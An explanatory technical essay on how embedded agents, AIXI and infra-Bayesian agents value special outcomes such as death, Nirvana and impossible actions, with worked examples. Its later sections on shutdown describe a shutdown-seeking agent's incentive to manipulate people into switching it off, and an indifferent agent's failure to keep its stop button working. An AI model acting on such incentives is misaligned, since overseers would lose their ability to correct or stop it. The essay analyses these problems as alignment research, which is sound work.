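# How agents that cannot fully model themselves should value special outcomes: death, Nirvana and impossible actions

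## Why a model that leaves out the agent needs special outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to use a model of the world to work out the probable results of each course of action, then follow the one with the best average result. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models, as a person or a robot is. It cannot hold a complete model, because a complete model would have to include the agent and everything the agent is about to do. Theorists fill the gaps in its model with *special outcomes*, which they add to the model, or single out in it, to represent something the model cannot otherwise describe. For example, one theory treats missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, and sets the reward of death at zero. Theorists stipulate the utilities of special outcomes, and the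 values they choose can determine what the agent does.

### Policies, environments and expected utility

In the usual set-up the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the two go on taking turns. A *history* is the record of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never come about. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after every history and action. *Utility* is a number that measures how good a complete history is. The *expected utility* of a policy π in an environment μ is the average utility of the complete histories h, each weighted by its probability:

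EU(π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · U(h)

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, twice, and its utility is the number of coins it gets. The left lever pays a coin with probability 0.6. The right lever pays a coin with probability 0.9 if the left lever paid on the previous pull, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Pulling left both times has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The best policy is to pull left first, then pull right if the first pull paid and left if it didn't. This yields two coins with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, one coin with probability 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30, and nothing with probability 0.16, for an expected utility of 1.38. Calculating this requires a probability and a utility for every history the policy could produce. A model needs special outcomes when one of those numbers is missing.

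### Inside and outside the world

The lever example assumes the Cartesian picture, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. The best-known Cartesian agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can overwrite the player's way of deciding.

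*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such a gamer, Alexei, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her environment and made of the same stuff. Her inputs and outputs have no sharp boundary, and which action she takes is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this embedded picture by treating the environment as a universal computer whose state transitions also carry out the agent's computation.

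### Why a perfect self-model fails

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of such agents. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent like Emmy cannot just put an exact model of itself into its model of the world.

An agent may consult its self-model before choosing between two levers, then pull the one the model didn't predict. If the model predicts "left", the agent pulls right, and if it predicts "right", the agent pulls left, so neither prediction is correct. Replacing the flat prediction with a probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent pulls left whenever the model gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The true probability of left is then one in the first case and zero in the second, so no probability the model gives is correct.

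Few agents are this contrary, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can be right even about a contrarian if it keeps its prediction private. But a self-model is a prediction that the agent sees. A program can contain its own source code, but it can't find out what it will do by running all of that code, because it would have to run the part that runs the code, and so on without end.

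Kosoy's other reason is that an agent lacks the computing power to model an environment that contains it. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does. An environment that contains the agent takes at least as much, so the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this irreflexivity and extends it to other minds. If a predictor named Omega models Bob perfectly, Bob's model of Omega must be imperfect, because a perfect one would contain a perfect model of Bob. AIXI has the same problem at a higher level, since it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

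A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. For example, computing the size of the largest fully linked group is infeasible for big networks, and so is computing the size of the largest group with no links. But a learner can tell these two functions apart with one query, because on a fully linked network of n points the first gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody can expect to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it makes this part of the argument a judgement about realistic agents rather than a proof about all agents.

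One serious exception is an agent with access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random when the true probability lies exactly on the threshold in question. If the contrarian asks whether it will pull left with probability above one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The agent does the opposite of each answer, so it pulls left with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use such oracles to build agents with consistent beliefs about their own policies. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, design agents that predict their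 own actions along with their observations. However, no reflective oracle is computable, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes. Some are *limit computable*, which means a program can get closer and closer to the oracle's answers but can never determine how close it is. An agent that must finish its calculation before it acts therefore still cannot rely on one to predict itself.

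### Choosing without a full set of probabilities

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them on evidence, and its best guarantees depend on realizability. If the assumption holds, the agent's predictions converge on the truth as long as it keeps to its policy, but otherwise they may never converge at all.

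In Gelb's example, an agent assumes that a coin's flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After n flips with k heads, it should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads, so it assigns heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run the agent considers tails more likely, but the next 64 flips are heads.

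The alternative is to leave some things without a probability. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. An agent can represent it with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its own boundary.) A credal set can specify one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. For example, on AXRP Kosoy described a hypothesis about an endless string of bits that fixes every second bit at zero and allows the others to be anything, even a sequence no computer could produce.

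With no single distribution to average over, the agent needs another rule for choosing. *Maximin* tells it to find the lowest expected utility that each policy could have over the set, and to choose the policy for which that lowest value is highest. Say a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and the agent may take one of three offers:

| Offer | Expected value if heads has probability 0.3 | Expected value if heads has probability 0.6 | Lowest |
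|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads | $3.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| $10 on tails | $7.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $5.20 for certain | $5.20 | $5.20 | $5.20 |

Only the two end distributions need checking, because the expected value changes linearly between them. An agent using maximin takes the certain $5.20. A Bayesian who thought the two ends equally likely would give heads a probability of 0.45 and bet on tails, with an expected value of $5.50. A Bayesian who gave the upper end a probability of 0.9 would bet on heads, with an expected value of $5.70.

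Infra-Bayesianism builds its hypotheses from credal sets, assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, and applies maximin within each one. The minimum is called *Murphy* and is pictured as an opponent who picks the worst environment that the hypothesis permits, though no such opponent need exist.

Pessimism protects a maximin agent against a bad prior, but it can lower the agent's reward when a good prior is available. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a small simulation. Agents chose between two levers, and in "risky" worlds the lever with the higher reward also carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent began by believing that 1 per cent were, its median shortfall against the best possible policy was about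 610, against 9.6 for the maximin agent. A Bayesian that began with the right figure did exactly as well as maximin. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the maximin agent fell short by 39.6 and a well-informed Bayesian by 0.4.

The insurance helps most when something in the environment predicts the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. Bob wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. If he had an even chance of being right, he would gain five cents on average. But Omega foresees both the correct answers and Bob's replies, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An agent whose credal set covers every way Omega might pick the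 question declines, because any bet has a negative worst case.

### Newcomb's problem

Unlike Bob, who could walk away, the agent in Newcomb's problem has to act on what it thinks of the predictor. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. The agent knows that a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). It also knows that a very reliable predictor has already forecast its choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

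| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box get $1,000,000 and people who two-box get $1,000. By the second argument, one-boxing has the higher average payoff even with a poor predictor, provided it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

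Newcomb's problem does not fit the definition of an environment given above, because the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's policy, while an ordinary environment depends only on actions and observations that have already occurred. It is a *policy-dependent environment*, one whose behaviour also depends on what the agent would do in other situations. If we replace it with two ordinary environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and let Murphy choose between them, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A maximin agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, when it could have had a million. The $0 comes from one-boxing when the box is empty, which never happens with a perfect predictor.

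### Three gaps in the agent's model

That cell is one of three places where the model of an embedded agent doesn't specify an outcome, so a theorist has to add a special one. Each case raises the questions of what utility the special outcome should get and how that utility affects the choice of policy.

If an agent's hypotheses are computer programs, some may stop producing observations, and the probabilities of all possible next observations then add up to less than one (a *semimeasure*). Suppose a risky action gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.8 and the model leaves the other 0.2 unassigned, while a safe action gives 7. The agent takes the risky action if the unassigned probability is given a utility of 0, which makes that action worth 8, but takes the safe one if it is given −10, which makes the risky action worth 6.

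In Newcomb's table, the prediction of the agent is false in the cells with $0 and $1,001,000. Infra-Bayesianism replaces both payoffs with an imaginary reward called *Nirvana*, which is infinite or as large as the scale allows, so that Murphy has no reason to choose an environment in which the prediction is wrong.

An agent that knows its own code may be able to prove that it will not take the $10 note on the table. The usual way to value an action is to average over the cases in which the agent takes it. Here there are no such cases, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant show. The agent still needs a value for taking the $10 note to compare that action with taking the $5 note beside it.

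## Unassigned probability treated as the agent's death

AIXI receives a numerical reward with each observation. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the history so far and computes probabilities for the next observation and reward. A hypothesis ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI averages the hypotheses by weight into a mixture ξ and follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under ξ. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. Because some of the programs stop producing output, ξ is only a semimeasure, which means its probabilities can sum to less than one.

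### Where the missing probability comes from

The missing probability is easiest to see in a simpler predictor that forecasts a string of bits and takes no actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe it as a universal computer that runs random bits as its program. The probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. Suppose the output begins with 0101 with probability 0.010, with 01010 with probability 0.006, and with 01011 with probability 0.001. The other 0.003 is the probability of programs that print 0101 and then nothing else. Given 0101, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is assigned to neither.

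That remainder is the *semimeasure loss*. For an agent that has seen the history h and just taken the action a, the formula is

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible next observation e, including its reward.

Deleting the faulty programs isn't possible in practice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can separate the programs whose probabilities always add up to one from the rest. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be stuck for good, or it may print the next bit one step later. One can still define a mixture that leaves out every program with finite output, but Leike and Hutter report that this mixture is not even limit computable, so no program can produce estimates that converge to its values.

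### Death as a state with zero reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting a semimeasure's loss, the probability it leaves unassigned, as the agent's estimate of its own probability of dying. A policy needs a history ending in an observation to choose the next action, so if no observation arrives, the agent never acts again, which they call death. For every sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

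What death is worth to the agent follows from the formula for the value of a policy. With a constant discount factor γ, the value after history h is

V(h) = Σ ν(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V(h, a, e)]

where a is the action the policy gives after h, and r is the reward that comes with e. The factor 1 − γ normalises the result, so that a reward of 0.5 at every step forever has a value of 0.5. The formula doesn't mention death. It adds up what happens in the cases where another observation arrives, and the missing probability contributes nothing to the sum.

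Martin and colleagues show that this amounts to giving death a reward of zero. They turn the semimeasure into an ordinary model in three steps:

1. Add a new "death" observation with a reward of 0.
2. Give it the missing probability, so that the probabilities now add up to one.
3. Once it has occurred, make it recur at every later step, whatever the agent does.

Every policy has the same value in the new model as in the old one, because the two sums differ only in the terms for the death observation, and each of those is a discount times zero times a probability. An agent that maximises value will therefore behave identically in both. The zero comes from leaving the death branch out of the sum, so nobody has to specify it. In Wyeth and Hutter's description, the agent keeps the discounted rewards it has already received and gets nothing further.

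This result depends on the definition of value. Leike and Hutter discuss an earlier definition by Hutter, which takes the histories that last m steps, adds up their rewards weighted by probability, and then lets m grow without limit. That sum leaves out histories that end earlier, including the rewards the agent received before it died. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, it survives m steps with probability 0.9^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows, and so does the value of its policy. Martin and colleagues use the step-by-step formula above, which still counts rewards received before death.

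### Certain death

Martin and colleagues separate the effect of the loss from the effects of learning by beginning with AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its true environment μ. They assume that AIμ always has at least one action whose value isn't zero, since otherwise it has no interesting decision to make.

An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of exactly zero, because every term in the sum is multiplied by zero. If rewards are bounded and never negative, any action with a non-zero value must have a positive value, so AIμ prefers it and avoids death.

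If the rewards are instead bounded and always negative, any action that leaves some chance of another observation has a value below zero, because it also leaves some chance of another negative reward. Death is still worth zero, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, even though nothing else about the environment has changed.

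### A chance of death

These two results cover only actions that are certain to kill the agent. An agent that faces a smaller risk of death has to weigh it against the rewards, and the scale of the rewards matters there too.

Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The safe action pays 0.5 at every step. The risky action pays 0.8, but after each step there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent dies. Always playing safe has a value of 0.5. The value V of always taking the risk satisfies

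V = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

where one 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance of survival. This gives V = 0.08/0.19, or about 0.421, so the agent plays safe.

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the safe action's reward to −0.5 and the risky action's to −0.2. The safe policy now has a value of −0.5, and the risky policy has a value of −0.02/0.19, or about −0.105, so the agent takes the risk.

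| | Always safe | Always risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, death pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.421 | Safe |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death pays 0 | −0.5 | −0.105 | Risky |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death pays −1 | −0.5 | −0.579 | Safe |

In ordinary expected utility theory, adding the same constant to every utility never changes a choice. If b is the constant, then

Σ P(h) · (U(h) + b) = Σ P(h) · U(h) + b · Σ P(h)

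The probabilities of the complete histories add up to one, so every policy gains exactly b and the policies keep the same ranking. Leike and Hutter therefore allow rescaling of rewards only when the environment is a proper probability measure.

With a semimeasure, the probabilities can sum to less than one, by an amount that depends on the policy. In the example, the agent that plays safe lives through all of its discounted future, so subtracting 1 from the rewards it gets while alive lowers its value by 1. The agent that takes the risk expects to live through only 0.1/0.19 of its future, or about 53 per cent, so the same subtraction lowers its value by only 0.526. The other 47 per cent comes after death, where the reward is still zero. If death's reward is also lowered by 1, as in the last row of the table, both policies lose 1 and the agent plays safe again. Multiplying all the rewards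 by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, because death's reward stays at zero.

The agent's choice can flip while the rewards are still positive. Subtracting 1/6 from every reward gives both policies a value of 1/3. Subtracting 0.2 leaves rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent prefers the risky policy, with a value of about 0.316 against 0.3. Lowering the rewards by some amount while death stays at zero has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving the rewards alone and giving it that amount at every step after its death. A designer who treats the reward scale as a convention is therefore also choosing how much the agent values death.

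Wyeth and Hutter have a similar example in which death comes before the payment. At each step, one action pays 1, and the other pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The safe policy has a value of 1 and the risky one a value of 2/3. Subtracting 2 from each payment changes these values to −1 and 0, so here too the agent's preference reverses.

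### Growing confidence in survival

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn from its observations how dangerous its environment is, and it can't observe its own death.

Martin and colleagues compare the true environment μ, which is risky, meaning that it has some semimeasure loss, with a normalised copy that divides the probabilities at each step by their sum. If μ gives two observations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 missing, the copy gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Both make the same predictions about what the agent will see next if it survives, but in the copy the agent never dies. AIXI considers both hypotheses.

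Each time AIXI survives a step, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of its belief in μ to its belief in the copy by 1 − L, where L is the loss at that step. The ratio can therefore never rise. The only event that would count in favour of μ is the agent's death, after which the agent can't update.

Suppose an agent faces a 10 per cent chance of death per step and starts out thinking the true environment and the deathless copy equally likely. After it survives 20 steps, the ratio of the true environment's probability to the copy's has fallen from 1 to 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The agent now gives the true environment a probability of about 0.11 and estimates its chance of dying at the next step at 1.1 per cent, when the real chance is 10 per cent.

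The updating is correct. If many such agents started out, half in each environment, about 11 per cent of the survivors after 20 steps would be in the risky one, which matches the probability each survivor assigns. But every survivor in the risky environment is overconfident about its safety, and nothing it could observe would correct this.

The overconfidence affects what the agent does. Let q be its probability that the risky action carries the 10 per cent chance of death rather than no danger, and use the original rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. Always taking the risk has a value of 0.421q + 0.8(1 − q), which is more than 0.5 when q is below about 0.79. An agent that starts at q = 0.5 takes the risk, and if it survives it becomes more confident that the action is safe. An agent that starts at q = 0.9 plays safe forever, and its q never changes because the two hypotheses agree about what happens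 to an agent that plays safe. In both cases the prior determines the agent's choice, and experience never reverses it.

Martin and colleagues make the same point with a cliff. One action is perfectly safe and the other is a jump to certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never encounters any loss and gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. It can become sure that it will survive on its present course and still think that leaving that course would kill it.

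They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death at the next step tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. A good learner should conclude this in a safe environment, but AIXI does so in a risky one as well. The proof takes the squared difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the normalised copy, averages it over histories, and sums it over all time. The total is at most K · ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the copy. Because this sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so AIXI's predictions approach those of a model without death. The bound relies on AIXI's prior, and the result need not hold for Bayesian agents with other weights.

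A limit of this kind is informative only about agents that have a chance of living forever. An agent with a 10 per cent risk of dying at every step is certain to die eventually, so for that agent the step-by-step fall in the ratio is more informative.

### Does the loss measure death?

Martin and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that two definitions of death, as missing probability and as a state with zero reward, lead to the same behaviour. But this equivalence only shows how the agent treats missing probability, not that probability goes missing when the agent is in danger.

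Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that unassigned probability represents the agent's death, and they suggest reading it as ignorance about what comes next. There are reasons to share their doubt. A program that stops printing because it is caught in an endless calculation adds to the unassigned probability, even though the calculation has nothing to do with the agent's safety. A program that correctly models the agent's destruction may print blank observations forever and add nothing. After a long life, the unassigned probability is also close to zero in both safe and dangerous environments.

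If the reading is right, though, the reward scale gives designers some control over how hard an agent tries to stay alive. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way. Its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that a safe means of self-destruction is hard to design.

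*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a later version of the idea, in which the agent's goal is to be shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had objected that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off, and the later paper argues that this problem is not so serious. The agent in the model above does have this incentive if rewards are negative and it can't end the interaction by itself, because getting a human to end the interaction is then worth as much as any fatal action.

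### Making the agent indifferent to stopping

A designer can set the value of stopping equal to the expected value of continuing, instead of fixing it at zero. Armstrong (2010) proposed this in *Utility indifference* for an AI that its makers want to be able to blow up. Let E₁ be the set of possible worlds with a given history in which the agent is then stopped, E₀ the set with the same history in which it continues, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) the average utilities of the two sets. Each world ω in E₁ gets the new utility v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), and all other worlds keep their old utility u(ω). The two sets now have the same average, so the agent gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. In the safe-or-risky example, dying becomes worth as much as living on, and the risky policy has a value of 0.8 against 0.5 for the safe one. After subtracting 1 from every reward, the values are −0.2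 and −0.5, so the shift no longer changes the choice, but the agent takes the risk on either scale because it loses nothing by dying. Armstrong also notes that the correction requires dividing zero by zero if the agent works out that one of the two outcomes has probability zero. The main known defect is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the means of stopping it in working order. The criteria of Soares and colleagues, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates them, include a tendency to repair a broken shutdown button and to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down as it changes. An agent that is indifferent to being stopped will do neither if doing so takes any effort.

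## Unassigned probability treated as ignorance, or filled in

Unassigned probability can also represent the agent's ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter develop this reading, in which a program that stops printing makes no further predictions, but the world continues. The agent still uses the mixture ξ, but only as a practical way to pool the predictions of many programs. It doesn't have to believe that any of them is literally true.

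### The core of a semimeasure

In the earlier string example, the bit after 0101 was 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.1, and the other 0.3 was missing. If the string is certain to continue, the missing 0.3 has to go to 0, to 1, or partly to each, so the probability of 0 can be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and 1 gets the rest.

Wyeth and Hutter use the set of all such completions, which is known as the *core* of the semimeasure. A full probability distribution p belongs to the core of ν if

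p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

where an event is a set of infinite histories. Each member of the core keeps all the probability that ν assigns, and divides the loss at each history h among the infinite continuations of h. If ν has no loss, its core contains only ν itself.

The average of two members of the core also gives every event at least as much probability as ν does, so the core is convex and can serve as a credal set. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) relies on the same correspondence in the theory of random sequences, identifying each semimeasure with the closed convex set of full distributions above it.

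The probabilities of histories depend on the agent's policy, so each policy has its own core. Murphy has less freedom here than with an arbitrary credal set, because Murphy can choose only how to assign the missing probability.

### The Choquet integral

To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for each core. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for utilities that are never negative is

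∮ U dν = ∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards

Here ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. For a full distribution, the integral equals expected utility. If some utilities are negative, one can add a constant to make them all positive, take the integral, and then subtract the constant.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to an outcome worth 10 and 0.3 to an outcome worth 4. The only other possible outcome is worth 1, and the remaining 0.2 is unassigned. Every outcome is worth at least 1, so the guaranteed probability is 1 for levels up to 1. It is 0.8 for levels from 1 to 4 and 0.5 for levels from 4 to 10. The integral is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.4.

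Murphy would put the missing 0.2 on the outcome worth 1, which also gives 5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 6.4. A theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler shows that the two methods agree for every bounded utility function. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore uses maximin over the core.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which the history may stop. A history that stops at h gets the lowest utility that any infinite continuation of h could have. Stopping is still a special outcome, but its utility follows from the utilities of complete histories.

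### Which values of death this reproduces

If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every later step. A history that stops is then worth the discounted rewards received so far, exactly as under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral in this case equals the step-by-step value formula. A pessimistic reading of ignorance therefore produces the same behaviour as the zero-reward death state of Martin and colleagues.

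The two readings differ if the lowest possible reward isn't zero. Wyeth and Hutter's own example had a safe action that paid 1 and a risky one that paid 2 but had an even chance of ending the interaction first. They note that the Choquet integral of the risky policy is higher than its value under the death reading, because no reward in the example is as low as zero. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation pays 1 forever, and the risky policy's value W satisfies

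W = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × W)

This gives W = 4/3 for the risky policy, compared with 1 for the safe policy. Under the death reading, the risky policy was worth only 2/3. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because no outcome its model allows is worse than the safe action's reward.

With negative rewards, no Choquet integral reproduces the death reading. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards from −1 to 0 receives −0.2 once, and then the history stops. The death reading gives a total of −0.02, but the ignorance reading always assumes the worst continuation, which gives −0.92. With the range of rewards fixed, the ignorance reading can't describe an agent that would rather die than live through the worst possible future, or one that considers death worse than any future.

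### The safe-or-risky choice under ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter don't apply their formula to the choice between a safe 0.5 and a risky 0.8, but the calculation is short. Let m be the reward per step in the worst continuation. The worst-case value W of always taking the risk satisfies

W = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × W + 0.1 × m)

so W = (0.08 + 0.09m)/0.19. With rewards from 0 to 1, m is 0 and W is about 0.421, as before, and the agent plays safe. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the range to −1 to 0, so m is now −1. The risky policy is worth (−0.02 − 0.09)/0.19, or about −0.579, against −0.5 for the safe one. The agent still plays safe, whereas under the death reading the same shift made it take the risk.

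Every distribution in the core sums to one, so the shift lowers the worst-case value of every policy by 1 and doesn't change how the policies rank.

The designer still partly influences the value of stopping by choosing the lowest reward that the model allows. If 0.5 and 0.8 were the only possible rewards, m would be 0.5, the risky policy would be worth about 0.658, and the agent would take the risk. The two policies are equally good when m is 1/6. If the designer also lists a reward of 0 as possible, m falls below 1/6 and the agent avoids the risk, even though no known action leads to that reward.

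### Estimates that only rise

The ignorance reading also makes values easier to compute. A number is *lower semicomputable* if some program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to it. Each estimate is a lower bound, but the true value could be much higher. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function and the semimeasure are both lower semicomputable, so are the Choquet integral and its highest value over all policies.

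In an example where utilities run from −1 to 0, programs with a total probability of 0.5 have printed an outcome worth −0.2 after an hour of computation, and the others have printed nothing. The worst-case expected utility is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. Programs with a further probability of 0.3 then print an outcome worth −0.5, which raises the worst-case value to −0.45. New output can only raise this value, because it moves probability away from the worst outcome.

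Under the death reading, where stopping is worth zero, the same output lowers the estimate from −0.1 to −0.25. If rewards can be positive or negative, new output can raise or lower the estimate, so the value under this reading is not lower semicomputable in general.

Rising estimates don't settle which action an agent should take, though. If the estimate is 0.40 for one action and 0.35 for another, the second may still overtake the first, and the agent can't tell when it is safe to stop waiting.

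### Is pessimism justified?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is. They think treating unassigned probability as ignorance is not by itself a reason to expect the worst, and they suggest looking for a justified way to normalise the semimeasure instead. The usual proposal, from Ray Solomonoff, is to ignore programs that make no prediction and scale up the others. In the string example, this turns 0.6 and 0.1 into 6/7 and 1/7.

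Normalisation also has a practical advantage. If an adversary controls part of a sequence, the normalised mixture can learn to predict the bits that follow a rule, while the unnormalised mixture can fail to. But normalised estimates can fall as well as rise as more programs are found. If another program gave the bit 1 a further 0.2, the normalised probability of 0 would drop from 6/7 to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also see no clearly right way to redistribute the missing probability.

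Stability under a shift of the reward scale can't decide between these options, because any rule that assigns all of the missing probability has it. The rules still recommend different actions:

| Treatment of missing probability | Risky policy, original rewards (safe is 0.5) | Risky policy, rewards lowered by 1 (safe is −0.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 | 0.421 | −0.105 | Safe, then risky |
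| Worst continuation | 0.421 | −0.579 | Safe both times |
| Even mix of worst and best continuation | 0.658 | −0.342 | Risky both times |
| Normalisation | 0.8 | −0.2 | Risky both times |

The best reply to the doubt is that the agent is an optimiser, so it does well where it can predict the results of its actions and choose the good ones. Where it can't predict them, it should expect an ordinary result, which will usually be worse than one it had chosen. This is a good reason for valuing the unknown less, but not for giving it the minimum value. If an ordinary continuation in the example is worth 0.3 per step, the agent should take the risk, since 0.3 is above 1/6.

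AIXI's own prior also gives some weight to pessimistic predictions. For any simple history h, a short program, which therefore has a high weight, predicts sensibly up to h and then prints the lowest reward forever. But an equally short program prints the highest reward forever instead, so this supports using a weighted average of the worst and best continuations. With rewards from 0 to 1, the agent takes the risk once the best continuation has more than a sixth of the weight. The infra-Bayesian argument for using the minimum is instead that it guarantees the agent at least that much utility in every permitted environment.

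### Filling the gap with a reflective oracle

The agent's model does not include the agent itself, whether unassigned probability is read as death or as ignorance. Including it requires a prior with a *grain of truth*, one that gives some probability to what the other agents in the environment really do, even when they reason the same way the agent does.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any mixture of these policies also has this form, so the policies each player considers can include the one the other actually uses. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's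 last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider.

A reflective oracle solves this problem for a very large class of policies, and fills in missing probability along the way. A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T prints 1 on x with a probability above p. T may consult the oracle too. The oracle has to satisfy two conditions:

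1. If T prints 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
2. If T prints 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

Consider a program that prints 0 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.1 and no for any p above 0.4, but can answer either way in between. An agent can find the point where the answers change from yes to no by repeatedly halving the interval, then use that point as the probability of 1. If the answers change at 0.25, the completed program prints 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 with probability 0.75. This selects one member of the core, whereas the worst-case reading keeps every member.

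*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* completes every hypothesis in this way. All programs that query the same oracle, including programs that run other programs, then get the same completions. The mixture of all the completed hypotheses is also a completed hypothesis, and a program with access to the oracle can carry out the best policy for any completed hypothesis.

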